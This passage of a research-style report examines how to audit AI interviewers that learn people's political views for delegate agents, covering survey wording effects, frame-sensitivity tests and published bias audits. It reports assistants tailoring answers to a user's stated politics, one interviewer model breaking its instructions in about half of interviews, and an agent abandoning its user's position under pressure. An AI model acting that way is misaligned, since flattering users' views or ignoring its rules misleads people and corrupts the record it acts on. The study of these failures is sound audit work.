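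People's wish to be consistent may explain the reduction, which was 54% among those who correctly reported whether their answer had changed and close to zero among those who did not. Jordan and colleagues consider this only suggestive, because people reported this after the experiment, which could have affected who reported correctly.

The recommendation still holds because a baseline removes so much noise. In the three experiments that, like the audit described here, had separate groups, it cut the standard error by 31% to 48%. Without a baseline, the hypothetical audit would need 500 people per group instead of 200 to detect the same 0.32-point shift. If the 20% reduction applies, an audit with a baseline will on average come closer to the truth than one without if the real shift is under about 0.7 points. With 2,000 people per group, noise matters less and the bias matters more, so the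 limit drops to about 0.2 points. A large audit should therefore leave some people without a baseline.

The standard way to test whether asking baseline questions changes the dialogue's effect is the *Solomon four-group design*. Two groups answer the baseline questions and two do not. Within each pair, one group has the dialogue and the other doesn't. The auditor estimates the dialogue's effect separately in each pair. Any difference between the two estimates, beyond chance, is due to having asked the baseline questions.

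This design needs far more people than most auditors can recruit. With 200 people in each of the four groups, it can reliably detect a difference between the two estimates only if the difference is about 0.6 points or more. If a baseline reduces a true shift of 0.40 to 0.32, detecting that loss of 0.08 takes about 11,000 people per group. An auditor with a small budget would do better to rely on the large study and treat the estimated shift as probably somewhat too low. However, none of the six experiments in that study involved an AI interview.

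If answering fixed questions first makes people less likely to change their minds, an audit with a baseline may underestimate how much a delegate that goes straight into conversation shifts its users' views. The simplest solution is for builders to include the baseline questions in the delegate itself, which also provides a record to compare with later answers.

### People who say what they think the researcher wants

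Participants in a study may guess its purpose and give the answers they think the researcher wants, which psychologists call a *demand effect*. Someone who answers a question about the ban, discusses the ban with an AI and then sees the same question again could easily conclude that the researcher hopes their answer will change.

In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2019), the political scientists Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson tested whether participants change their answers to fit what researchers expect. They repeated five earlier experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told a randomly chosen group what the researchers expected to find. The information did not alter the results. Even paying people to give the expected answers did not consistently work.

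These findings make it unlikely that demand effects would explain a sizeable shift in an ordinary online survey. They are weaker evidence about a conversation, where a friendly agent can react to each reply and people may want to please it. The auditor is partly trying to measure this effect, because the delegate will act on the parent's support for the ban even if the parent gave it because the agent seemed to welcome it. The answers on the plain form, which the agent can't see, help to distinguish politeness from a real change of mind. If the parent gives one answer to the agent and another on the form, the delegate's record is wrong even though the parent's view hasn't changed.

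An auditor can also make the purpose harder to guess by mixing the main question with others on unrelated issues and giving the control group's chat the same introduction as the interview. The follow-up is a further check because, weeks after the interview, people are less likely to repeat an answer they gave only to be polite.

### People with no settled view

The most basic objection is that many people have no view for the dialogue to shift. Philip Converse made the classic case in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), using interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their answers should have matched less well over four years than over two, but they matched about equally well. Converse concluded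 that a small group had firm opinions on the question and the rest answered as if at random.

Zaller and Feldman's theory of mixed considerations interprets such instability more charitably. Under both interpretations, a person's baseline answer poorly predicts what they would say a week later.

The audit's comparison is fair whether the interview changes opinions people already hold or supplies opinions they lack, because people are randomly assigned to the two groups. Even if everyone picked an answer to the question about the ban at random, the groups would have about the same average unless the interview made some answers more likely than others. The difference between the averages would measure how much the interview shifted the answers.

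The objection does change what the result means. A shift is a departure from a real view if the person held one firmly, but if they were guessing, the interview has replaced one arbitrary answer with another, and the delegate has no obvious reason to follow the baseline answer. Separating people who were sure of their first answer from those who were unsure or chose "no opinion" shows which case is more common. If nearly all the shifts are in the second group, a builder has more reason to let the delegate abstain for them than to restore their original answers.

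The audit also needs more participants when people's views are unsettled. On a shareholder proposal that few people have heard of, the correlation between first and second answers may be closer to 0.6 than 0.8. Detecting a shift of 2 points out of 100 would then take about 2,800 people per group, twice as many as on a more familiar issue.

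## Wording questions so that they favour no answer

When an audit finds a shift, the questions' wording is a good place to look for the cause, because a builder can change it in minutes. *Neutral framing* means wording and context that make no answer easier or more attractive than the others. Since the 1940s, survey researchers have been testing how close a question can come to this.

### What survey experiments found

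In 1941, Donald Rugg published an experiment in which some Americans answered the question "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" Others got the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". Answering no to the first should mean the same as answering yes to the second, but 75% would "not allow" the speeches and only 54% would "forbid" them, according to CBS News. Rugg's explanation, quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, was that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent.

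If the two groups were alike, 25% of Americans would have allowed the speeches and 46% would not have forbidden them, so at least 21% would have neither allowed nor forbidden them. A delegate that asked one of these people about allowing the speeches would vote to restrict them, while one that asked about forbidding them would vote against a restriction.

*Experiments in Question Wording, Form, and Context in Attitude Surveys, 1971-1980* (Schuman and Presser, 2006) contains data from over 200 such experiments in 34 surveys. Schuman and Presser tested "forbid" and "allow" again, and also varied the order of the answers, whether a question named both sides, and whether it offered a "don't know" option.

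A recurring problem is *agreement bias*, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever statement they are given. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (Schuman and Scott, 1988) reports that changing the form of an agree-disagree question in the General Social Survey, which has long been run in the United States, altered the answers in 1974, and that the effect generally appeared again in 1982. The same was true of adding a "don't know" option to a question about how courts treat criminals.

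The main question in the hypothetical audit has this weakness, because it asks people how far they agree that the government should ban social media for under-15s. People answer the same question before and after the interview, so the bias mostly cancels out when the shift is measured. But it still affects the vote, so a delegate should get its instructions from a question that names both sides, such as "Should the government ban social media for under-15s, or should it stay legal for them?"

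An open question avoids the problem of choosing which answers to offer, but people may not mention an answer they would have picked from a list. In an experiment on what children most need to learn for life, 61.5% of people given a list picked "to think for themselves", while only 4.6% of those without a list mentioned it. An interviewer that adds examples of possible answers to an open question is partly supplying a list.

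The order of questions matters too. In a 1948 experiment, Americans were far more willing to let Communist reporters into the United States if the interviewer had first asked whether Communist countries should admit American reporters. The earlier question reminded them of fairness, an effect that no one could detect from the wording of the later question alone.

Averaging the answers to several questions about an issue reduces retest noise but doesn't adequately solve the wording problem, as *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis* (Schuman and Presser, 1977) found. Four questions that all say "ban" will share whatever effect that word has. The paper also found that some choices of wording, including a word's tone, can change how opinions appear to vary with education. A wording effect may also depend on the country. *Lack of replication or generalization?* (Silber,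 Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022) explains one such effect by cultural values, so a question that passes a test in one country needs testing again in others.

*Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (Dennis Chong and James Druckman, 2007) examined how people respond to competing arguments. Strong arguments from both sides tended to cancel out. A strong argument outweighed a weak one, and strength mattered more than repetition. Including a reason for each side therefore makes a question fair only if the two reasons are about equally persuasive, which the AI's builder has to test.

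### A test with two versions

*Frame sensitivity* is how much the average answer differs between two fair but differently framed versions of a question. A builder can measure it as follows:

1. Ask a supporter and an opponent of the proposal to write one version each. They may lead with the consideration they care about most, but neither may include a claim that the other considers false.
2. Keep everything else the same, including the answer options, their order and any background text.
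3. Decide how large a difference would be acceptable.
4. Give each person only one version, chosen at random, to avoid carryover.
5. Subtract one average from the other and calculate the confidence interval.
6. If the interval extends past the limit, reword the question or put both considerations into it, and test again.
7. If no wording passes, mark the item as unfit for a delegate to act on.

Here is an example with invented figures. The supporter's version begins "Some people worry that social media harms children's mental health", and the opponent's begins "Some people think parents should decide what their children do online". Both then ask whether the government should ban social media for under-15s or keep it legal for them, with seven possible answers. The builder allows the average answers to the two versions to differ by at most 0.3 points, which is 5 points on a 100-point scale.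 They differ by more than that, so the builder puts both openings in one question and tests it on new people, with the openings in each order.

| Version (invented figures) | People | Average, 1 to 7 | In favour of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 200 | 4.6 | 58% |
| Parents' choice | 200 | 4.1 | 47% |
| Both, mental health first | 200 | 4.4 | 53% |
| Both, parents' choice first | 200 | 4.3 | 51% |

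The frame sensitivity of the original pair is 4.6 − 4.1 = 0.5 points. With a standard deviation of 1.8, as in the audit, the standard error is 1.8 × √(2/200) = 0.18, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 0.85. The item fails, and the choice of wording would also have decided the vote, because a majority favours the ban under only one of the versions.

The combined version looks much better, with a difference of only 0.1 between the two orders. But its interval runs from −0.25 to 0.45, which still extends past the limit, and the improvement from 0.5 to 0.1 could be due to chance. If the builder tested 1,000 people per order and got the same averages, the interval would shrink to between −0.06 and 0.26 and the item would pass. A stricter limit would require more people. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.12, or 2 points out of 100, would take about 3,500 per version.

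A low frame sensitivity doesn't prove that a question is neutral, because the versions may all lean the same way. All four versions here, for example, use the word "ban". If Rugg had compared two questions that both said "forbid", the difference might have been close to zero, and the comparison wouldn't have shown that "allow" gives a different result. The test's usefulness therefore depends on how much the people who write the versions disagree with each other.

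Like the audit, the test measures groups. At least 11% of the people in the example would support the ban under one version and not the other, but the test doesn't identify them.

### When a model writes the question

A builder can test a fixed question once and reuse it, but a language model may ask a follow-up in only one interview, so nobody can test it on 400 people first. Instructions are only a partial safeguard. In the experiment by Austin and colleagues, the interviewer broke a rule in about half of its interviews. A builder could let the model choose from follow-ups that have passed the two-version test, or test how the model tends to word its follow-ups over hundreds of interviews.

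Praise and surprise, which reveal the answer an interviewer seems to prefer, are easier to control. A builder can have the software insert the same short acknowledgement after every answer instead of letting the model write its own. The interview would feel stiffer, so people might give less detail.

Background facts are harder to keep neutral, because even a true and relevant fact can favour one side. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks what share of the budget should go to schools. If the AI replies that the current share is 30%, the person may take the figure as a recommendation. It is probably safest to have supporters and opponents both check a fixed briefing, which the model may repeat but not add to. When someone asks for a fact outside the briefing, the interviewer could answer and log the addition,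 so that an auditor can compare what each side heard.

The fourth difficulty is that a model that knows something about a person may treat them differently from the start, a problem with no close parallel in printed questionnaires. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes how ChatGPT infers demographic details about its users and keeps their opinions through its memory and custom instructions. Fortune (2025) reported on an MIT study of the 2024 US election in which models' answers shifted to varying degrees when users said things like "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic".

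### How assistants respond to a user's politics

The most detailed test of this is *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, September 2026), which ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3. The users were scripts, identical except for a randomly assigned political identity. Each script chatted for seven messages, revealing a view on one of five topics, then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models scored the replies. For abortion, the scale ran from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

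GPT-5.5 declined to take a position in only 7% of its answers on abortion. Its average answer was 8.40 to strongly liberal users and 4.82 to strongly conservative ones. The other five systems declined 76% to 100% of the time, counting answers that laid out both sides without choosing. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but in only about 3% of those to everyone else. People who get a balanced non-answer can't tell that the system took a position when answering someone with other views.

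In an elicitation dialogue, the replies before the direct question matter more, because that is when the person describes their views and the AI reacts. All six systems leaned to one side at some point during this stage. By the last of the user's four statements about abortion, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.92 to strongly conservative users and 6.91 to strongly liberal ones, and Mistral's averaged 3.65 and 8.26. Both systems then declined to answer about three-quarters of the direct questions. Grok argued against strongly liberal users instead of agreeing with them. A builder who checks only that an AI interviewer withholds its opinions when asked would miss this leaning. The analysis of these replies was exploratory and covered only abortion.

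On a deliberately trivial topic, pineapple on pizza, every system moved towards the user's view. Timoneda concludes that the systems hold back on politics as a matter of policy, not because they are unable to adapt. On climate change and Nazism, most systems gave everyone nearly the same answer, although Grok moved towards the views of climate sceptics. The pizza result is the worrying one for delegates, because many of the decisions that reach them, such as a grant to a software team or a shareholder proposal on reporting, are so obscure that developers have probably not trained their models to hold back on them. If so, an interviewer may agree with its user more readily on these matters than on abortion. People's views on these matters are also less settled.

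The audit used scripted users, so it shows how the systems' replies changed but not whether real people's opinions did. Most systems took so few positions on abortion that estimates of how far those positions followed the user are uncertain, though the estimates for GPT-5.5 are solid. Two of the tested systems also scored the replies, but Timoneda got the same main results using either one alone, and a human coder's scores on a sample were within one point of theirs 78% of the time.

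Real users have a longer history with their assistant, and their politics may be harder to read. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports a test in people's own accounts in the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections. In five states with competitive Senate races, 160 ChatGPT users installed a browser extension that sent each election question through their accounts twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Two AI judges, without being told whether memory was on, rated the answers from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side).

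Asking twice with memory off was a good design choice because ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, and the difference between those two answers measures that ordinary variation. The ratings of an answer with memory and one without differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than the ratings of the two answers without memory, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party.

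These effects are small, and the researchers call the analysis preliminary. How the slant appeared matters more for a builder than its size. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. An interviewer also emphasises some considerations over others when choosing what to ask about next, and a filter that looks for opinions or loaded words would miss a slant in those choices.

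The two audits aren't directly comparable, but the gaps in Timoneda's were much larger, plausibly because its users had just stated their view on the topic they asked about, while the Princeton participants relied on whatever ChatGPT had picked up from earlier chats. Someone briefing a delegate has also just stated their view on the topic at hand, but on other topics they often rely on what it has picked up from earlier chats.

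A delegate needs a memory of its user, but the model that asks the questions may not need one. A builder could have a model without access to the user's profile ask the opening question on each new issue, and give the profile only to the model that later represents the user. Switching off a commercial assistant's memory is less effective, because the model often still has access to the user's full name and approximate location, according to the Center for Information Technology Policy.

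### How developers test for even-handedness

Large developers run their own tests of political bias, which a builder may want to rely on. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair make the same kind of request from opposing sides. For example, one asks for an essay defending the Democrats' healthcare policy and the other for an essay defending the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies were equally helpful and well argued, whether they acknowledged the other side, and whether the model had refused.

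Sonnet 4.5 itself scored 94% for even-handedness and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Newer Claude models scored 95% and 96% in April 2026, according to AI Productivity. The grader's ratings matched GPT-5's on 92% of individual pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. Graders that agree can still miss the same problem. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

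OpenAI varies the slant of a single question. For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), researchers wrote about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from "liberal charged" through neutral to "conservative charged". A model then graded the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying it with charged language
- giving political opinions as the model's own
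- covering one side more than the other
- refusing without good reason

On a scale where 0 is unbiased and 1 is very biased, o3, the most biased earlier model, scored 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Emotionally charged liberal questions produced the most biased answers. OpenAI also estimates that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. This offers little reassurance to someone building a delegate, because the estimate covers responses on every subject, whereas nearly every message in an elicitation dialogue is about politics or policy. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October 2026, still refers to this test.

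Both tests would catch a model that openly favours a party, and an interviewer could also commit the first, second and fourth faults that OpenAI lists. But as Timoneda points out, the tests grade a single reply and vary the prompt rather than the user. Anthropic lists grading a single reply as a limitation. It says its later model, Claude Opus 5, went through a new test of longer conversations about election integrity, but resisting misuse over several messages is a different skill from interviewing fairly.

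The main problem with the developers' tests is that they grade answers, while an interviewer mostly asks questions. A model that refuses nothing, offers no opinions and describes both sides perfectly might well pass both tests, even if it asks every supporter of a proposal about its drawbacks and lets every opponent talk freely.

A builder can adapt the paired method to interviews. Two simulated people take opposite sides on the same proposal, giving answers of equal length and firmness, and the auditor compares the questions they get. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an interviewer asks for exceptions in 60 of 100 interviews with supporters and in 35 of 100 with opponents. The gap is 25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12 to 38, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The auditor can make the same comparison for approving remarks and for facts that help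 each side. The test is inexpensive, and the auditor can repeat it with every new model release. Repeating it matters because a new version can treat the two sides differently even when its average position barely changes. Timoneda found that the average position on abortion moved only from 5.10 to 4.72 between two versions of Grok, with refusals counted as 5, although the newer version had stopped siding with liberals and still sided with conservatives.

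Finding out whether an uneven question changes anyone's mind still takes an audit with real people.

### Whether a neutral question is possible

Fisher and colleagues argue that political neutrality is impossible. There is no neutral point between left and right, they say, since a moderate view is also a political position, and the ideal of neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility. In their view, taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can verify neutrality either, since the consequences of an action are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. They add that people with biases produce the data and ratings that shape a model, and that a model that was neutral on average could still be biased in a given conversation because its output is partly random.

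An interview question such as "Should the government ban social media for under-15s?" makes the present law the starting point, so people have to justify changing it. Skipping the question doesn't solve this, because the delegate then falls back on the model's default stance.

Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, Fisher and colleagues treat neutrality as a matter of degree. They propose eight ways for developers to approximate it, each with a drawback. Presenting all reasonable views, for example, can overwhelm people and make a weak position look as credible as a strong one. Labelling a biased answer as biased leaves the bias in place, and warnings didn't work in the writing-assistant experiments.

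Two of their eight approximations conflict, which matters for delegates. Under *uniform neutrality*, the system gives similar responses whoever is asking. They write this as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), where M is the system, x is the request, and K and L are what the system knows about two different users. Under *reflective neutrality*, the system mirrors each user's own leaning. A delegate needs reflective neutrality when it votes or argues, because its job is to represent the person. An interviewer needs uniform neutrality, because mirroring can harden a view that someone is still forming. A model that does both jobs in one conversation has to switch between the two, and Timoneda's results suggest that existing assistants start mirroring early.

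The usual reply to the argument that neutrality is impossible is that a limited kind is possible. Fisher and colleagues concede that a system might justify its behaviour without assuming that one idea of the good life is superior, at least among people who already accept values such as tolerance. For interviews there is a stronger reply. The builder only needs wording that can be replaced by a fair rival version without changing people's answers by more than a stated limit, which doesn't require a viewpoint outside politics. An experiment that assigns the wordings at random can test this without anyone knowing the builder's intentions or predicting the outcome of the vote.

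This reply works well for wording but much less well for the choice of what to ask. Someone who thinks the law should restrict the platforms and leave children alone has no good answer to either version of the question about the ban, even if the two averages are similar. Deciding which rival versions count as fair is also a political judgement, and asking users to judge doesn't settle it. Researchers at the Stanford Graduate School of Business measured slant by how people perceived models' answers, and found that a small change to the prompt made many models take a more neutral stance that more users trusted. But a question, like a slanted writing assistant, can seem fair to most people and still move their answers. A builder who publishes the versions, the limit and the results at least lets people who dispute the choice rerun the test with their own version.

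## Fixed questionnaires or adaptive questioning

Anyone who wants to rerun a wording test needs a question that the delegate asks everyone in the same words. But the more of the dialogue a builder fixes, the less the delegate can respond to what a particular person says. Builders have three main options:

- A *fixed questionnaire* puts the same questions to everyone.
- A *script with limited probes* fixes the main questions and lets the interviewer ask follow-ups within set rules.
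- *Adaptive questioning* leaves the model to choose each question from the answers so far, as on Habermolt.

| | Fixed questionnaire | Script with limited probes | Adaptive questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparability | High | High for the main questions, lower for the follow-ups | Low, because two people's records may cover different issues |
| Coverage | Only the issues its author thought of | The same issues, in more depth | Can reach issues nobody listed, but can also get stuck on one |
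| Misunderstanding | Hard to notice or repair | The interviewer can clear up the cases the author foresaw | The model can ask what someone meant, but may misread the reply |
| Room for influence | Wording and choice of issues, which a builder can test | The same, plus follow-ups that vary between people | The largest, and the hardest to test |

### Reading the question or explaining it

Survey researchers were debating this choice decades before language models could conduct interviews. In *standardised interviewing*, the interviewer reads each question exactly as written. In *conversational interviewing*, the interviewer can also discuss the question with respondents to make sure they understand it as intended.

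*Does Conversational Interviewing Reduce Survey Measurement Error* (Schober and Conrad, 1997) provides the classic evidence for conversation. People answered questions about fictional circumstances, so the researchers knew the right answers. Standardised interviews produced many wrong answers when the circumstances fitted the question awkwardly. For example, someone whose fictional purchase was a floor lamp had to decide whether it counted as furniture. Conversational interviews were almost 60% more accurate in such cases, but they took more than three times as long.

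The parent who wonders whether the family group chat counts as social media has the same kind of problem, which a short explanation would solve. Conversation seems to help people understand questions of opinion about as much as questions of fact.

The case for standardised interviewing is that an interviewer who explains a question can also steer the answer, and each interviewer may do so differently. If everyone hears the same words, the interviewer's phrasing can't explain why two people answer differently. Standardised interviewing is also cheaper. In *Conversational Interviewing and Data Quality*, Conrad and Schober concede that interviewers may not all behave the same way in conversation, but reply that people may still understand identical wording differently.

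In *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?*, West, Conrad and colleagues (2018) used a national face-to-face survey to test whether conversational interviewing leads interviewers to steer answers. If interviewers steer people in different ways, answers collected by the same interviewer should resemble one another more than answers collected by different ones. Conversational interviewing improved the quality of the answers and seldom increased this resemblance by much.

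That result is less comforting for a delegate, because the test compares interviewers and can't detect a habit that they all share. When one model conducts every interview, the test can't detect any of that model's habits.

*Clarifying Question Meaning* (Conrad and Schober, 2000) reports that few survey organisations consistently practise either extreme. Some that consider themselves standardised let interviewers read out a scripted clarification when people ask for one. A delegate's builder can easily copy this by attaching a fixed definition to each question. People who have misunderstood a question may not realise they should ask, so it is safer to show the definition to everyone. The builder then has to test the definition as part of the question's wording, since support for a social media ban may depend on whether "social media" includes video sites.

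### What a model gains by choosing its own questions

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) has the strongest results for adaptive questioning. Its 388 participants each had up to five minutes to convey their preferences in one of three tasks: which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. Some wrote a description unaided, and some in the article task labelled real examples. The rest answered questions from GPT-4, which either invented cases for them to judge, asked yes-or-no questions or asked open questions.

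Everyone then judged a set of new cases, such as 28 situations in which someone steals bread. GPT-4 read what each person had said earlier and estimated the probability that they would answer yes to each case. If it estimated 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. The researchers measured how much this score improved over the five minutes and gave credit for improving early.

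Open questions from the model worked better than the other approaches on the tasks about articles and email addresses, and about as well as descriptions people wrote unaided on the task about stealing bread. People found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description. The differences were less often statistically significant by the end of the five minutes, so part of the advantage was speed, which still matters for a delegate whose user has only two minutes.

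When people describe their preferences unaided, they tend not to notice what the description misses. In the article task, people rated how well their description covered their preferences at 5.3 out of 7 before they saw the new cases and 3.9 afterwards. In the email task, one person wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". Likewise, a shareholder who tells a delegate to oppose anything that raises costs might read a proposal that would raise them and support it. Asking about particular proposals is therefore a useful check on the general principles people state.

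The experiment also shows why a builder might want to limit the model's freedom. Li and colleagues first let people converse freely with the model, but it repeated itself, became incoherent or lost track of the task after the latest reply. Restricting it to one type of question helped, but another model, Mixtral, still tended to fixate on a topic. After one person mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction, Mixtral was still asking about it more than ten turns later. When the person asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked about articles on how running builds resilience in emergencies. A delegate that interviewed someone this way would learn a lot about one issue and fill in the others from its default stance.

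Li and colleagues also checked whether the model's questions had changed people's preferences, which few studies of this kind do. For each new case, they compared the share of people who said yes after answering the model's questions with the share who said yes after writing a description. The shares were generally similar, and they concluded that the questions had not shifted preferences.

This is weak evidence of safety. The comparison uses group averages, so changes of opinion in opposite directions would cancel out. The groups were also small. In the bread task, 91 people answered the model's questions and 30 wrote a description, so on a case that divides people evenly, the share giving a particular answer could differ between the groups by 20 percentage points by chance alone. Both groups spent several minutes thinking about the subject, so any effect of thinking about it would not show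 up in the comparison. Users reported that the questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of. That is welcome when someone is setting up a news feed but riskier on a policy question, and none of the three tasks concerned policy.

### How a fixed list can favour one side

Voting aids are the most familiar fixed questionnaires in politics. These websites ask voters to agree or disagree with a list of statements, then report which party's views are closest to theirs. Everyone gets the same list, which makes the advice look neutral.

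In *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection*, Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans (2009) tested whether the choice of statements changes the voting advice people receive. Using the views of a random sample of Belgian voters, they simulated 500,000 different sets of 36 statements and compared the advice each set would produce. The choice of statements had a considerable effect, and different sets favoured different parties.

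Suppose a voter agrees with party A on six issues and with party B on the other four. A voting aid that covers all ten recommends party A. If it covers only five, 66 of the 252 possible selections (26%) include more issues on which the voter agrees with party B, so those questionnaires would recommend the wrong party even if every question were worded perfectly. With seven issues, the share falls to 17%.

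In this example, the voter never changes their mind, so an audit that compares answers before and after would find no shift. The error arises when the software infers a view from a partial record. A delegate makes the same kind of inference when it votes on a proposal that its questionnaire didn't cover. If most of the core questions about companies concern the environment, a user who is strict about pollution and relaxed about executive pay may get a delegate that is strict about both.

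Deciding which selection is fair requires a standard. *A perfect match?* (2014) examined a Belgian voting aid by measuring how often it matched voters with the parties that should be close to them on a left-right scale. This check is sensible, but it works better for people whose views line up on that scale than for people who are left-wing on wages and right-wing on immigration. A builder could reduce the problem by asking about more issues and inviting people on opposing sides to add to the list.

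### Thirty students and their agents

*Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a test that thirty Stanford undergraduates ran before their toy legislature in 2026. They tested whether agents could learn their views through conversations the students could run as they liked. In the week before the test, the students voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals. They knew only that the instructors were collecting their preferences, not that their votes would later be used to score their agents.

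In class, each student then discussed their voting philosophy with an agent. The software stored their answers in a file and added the file to the agent's instructions. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, with no further training of the model itself. The students' approaches varied widely:

- One summarised the issues she cared about, then answered about twenty questions. She noticed that the agent kept returning to topics she had already covered, so she asked for ten rapid questions that would be hard for her. It moved on to gun control and healthcare.
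- One answered a handful of questions, then told the agent to interview him about his values and push back on his replies. The agent periodically summarised what it had learned, and he reacted to the summaries.
- One answered only five questions, but at length, explaining what rule to apply, what evidence to use and where the rule stopped.
- One let the agent choose the questions, then asked what it had assumed about him and how it would vote on other matters. It replied that he wanted transparency rather than restrictions, a principle he had never stated but recognised as right.
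- One had the agent read the newsletters she followed and write a "constitution" for her from them.

The instructors then compared the agents' votes on the ten proposals with the students' earlier answers. On average, an agent's votes matched its student's answers 62% of the time. The only two agents that matched on all ten were the one whose student had asked for hard questions and the one whose student had asked it to argue.

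The instructors think hard questions and debate are probably a good way to train such agents, although they say the strategies need repeated tests. They put the odds of two perfect scores at about 1 in 4,600 if the agents had been tossing coins. That figure is correct for 22 agents, but it would be about 1 in 2,450 for 30, and the article doesn't report how many agents they scored.

Coin tossing is also the wrong comparison. The agents were already doing better than that on average, so what matters is whether these two did better than the rest. If every agent had a 62% chance of matching each vote, the chance of a perfect score would be q = 0.62¹⁰ = 0.0084. Among 30 agents, the chance of two or more perfect scores would be

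1 − (1 − q)³⁰ − 30q(1 − q)²⁹ = 0.026,

or about 3%. For 22 agents it would be 1.5%. Two perfect scores would still be unusual, but far less so than 1 in 4,600 suggests.

Even that may overstate how surprising the perfect scores are, because some students are easier to predict than others. Suppose half of the agents had a 74% chance of matching each vote and half had a 50% chance, which also averages 62%. Two or more perfect scores would then occur 17% of the time with 30 agents and 10% with 22, regardless of the students' methods. The article also doesn't report how many other students tried hard questions or debate and got poor results. To find out whether a method works, the instructors would have to assign students to methods at random. Detecting an improvement from 62% to 72% on ten votes would take at least 35 students per method.

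The average also needs a better comparison. If most students voted the same way on most proposals, an agent with no information about its student could have scored well above 50%, and perhaps above 62%, by always voting with the class majority.

### Wrong agents or changed minds

The students didn't answer the ten proposals again after training their agents, so nobody can tell how many of the mismatches were the agents' mistakes. Suppose an agent has a chance *a* of voting as its student would vote now, and the student has a chance *s* of still giving last week's answer. If the two are independent, the expected match is

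m = as + (1 − a)(1 − s).

With m at 0.62, the agents are right 62% of the time if students never change their answers. If students would repeat only 80% of their answers, the agents are right 70% of the time, and if they would repeat only 70%, the agents are right 80% of the time. So an m of 0.62 could come from poor agents, or from fairly good agents whose students had changed their minds.

A second survey straight after the training would have shown how many answers had changed. To learn how many of those changes were retest noise, the instructors could have had a random half of the class take the second survey before training their agents.

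This matters in practice because of the debating student's method. *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 527 American participants, some of whom defended their own view of a political issue against an AI that argued the opposing case. Their views moved 0.43 standard deviations further towards the other side than those of people who defended their view in an essay. The estimate is imprecise because the essay groups had only 58 people, some of whom had to argue against their own view.

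Pushing back may therefore improve the agent's record and change the student's mind in the same conversation. A perfect score shows only that the agent's votes matched the answers the student had given a week earlier. If the debate had since changed his mind about one of the proposals, the agent was wrong about his current view.

The instructors similarly write that Claude sometimes helped by suggesting a principle that felt right once they saw it written down, but that at other times they seemed to be letting it think for them. The agent's remark about transparency could be an example of either.

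In the toy legislature a week later, each agent had 100 tokens for trading votes on three divisive proposals, and the students couldn't intervene. One student's agent switched sides on the proposal she cared about most. She suspected that she hadn't trained it enough to hold her position under pressure. A fixed question about how much each issue matters would collect some of the information the agents lacked from everyone, while a free conversation may never cover it.

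### A scripted interviewer with follow-ups

Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, built a voice interviewer that combined fixed questions with adaptive follow-ups. Its script had 15 questions, first about the person's life and work, then about the minimum wage, race and gender in hiring, and whether companies should favour local applicants. Each question came with a time limit and an instruction about what to find out. GPT-4o wrote the follow-ups, and the interviewer moved on when the time ran out or after three turns. It conducted more than 90 interviews in two days.

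Another model, GPT-4.1, read the transcripts and predicted whether people would support three proposals on these topics. It was right 82% of the time on average. This is hard to compare with the Stanford agents' 62%, because the interviewer had asked about the very topics of the vote. The researchers also seem to have compared the predictions with votes that people cast after the interview. If the interview had changed someone's view, predicting the new view would have counted as a success here but as a mistake in the Stanford test.

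The script shows how a fixed instruction can build in influence. One question asked whether people had concerns about raising the minimum wage to $30 an hour. If they couldn't think of any downsides, the interviewer could suggest some, such as higher prices and fewer jobs. Other questions drew attention to reasons for raising it, by asking what people would do with extra money or having them think about rent and food. These influences may balance out, but the researchers didn't test this. People who had the interview felt they had learned more about the topics, which Fulay and colleagues find notable because the interview asked for beliefs rather than giving information. But it did give some information to anyone who heard the suggested downsides.

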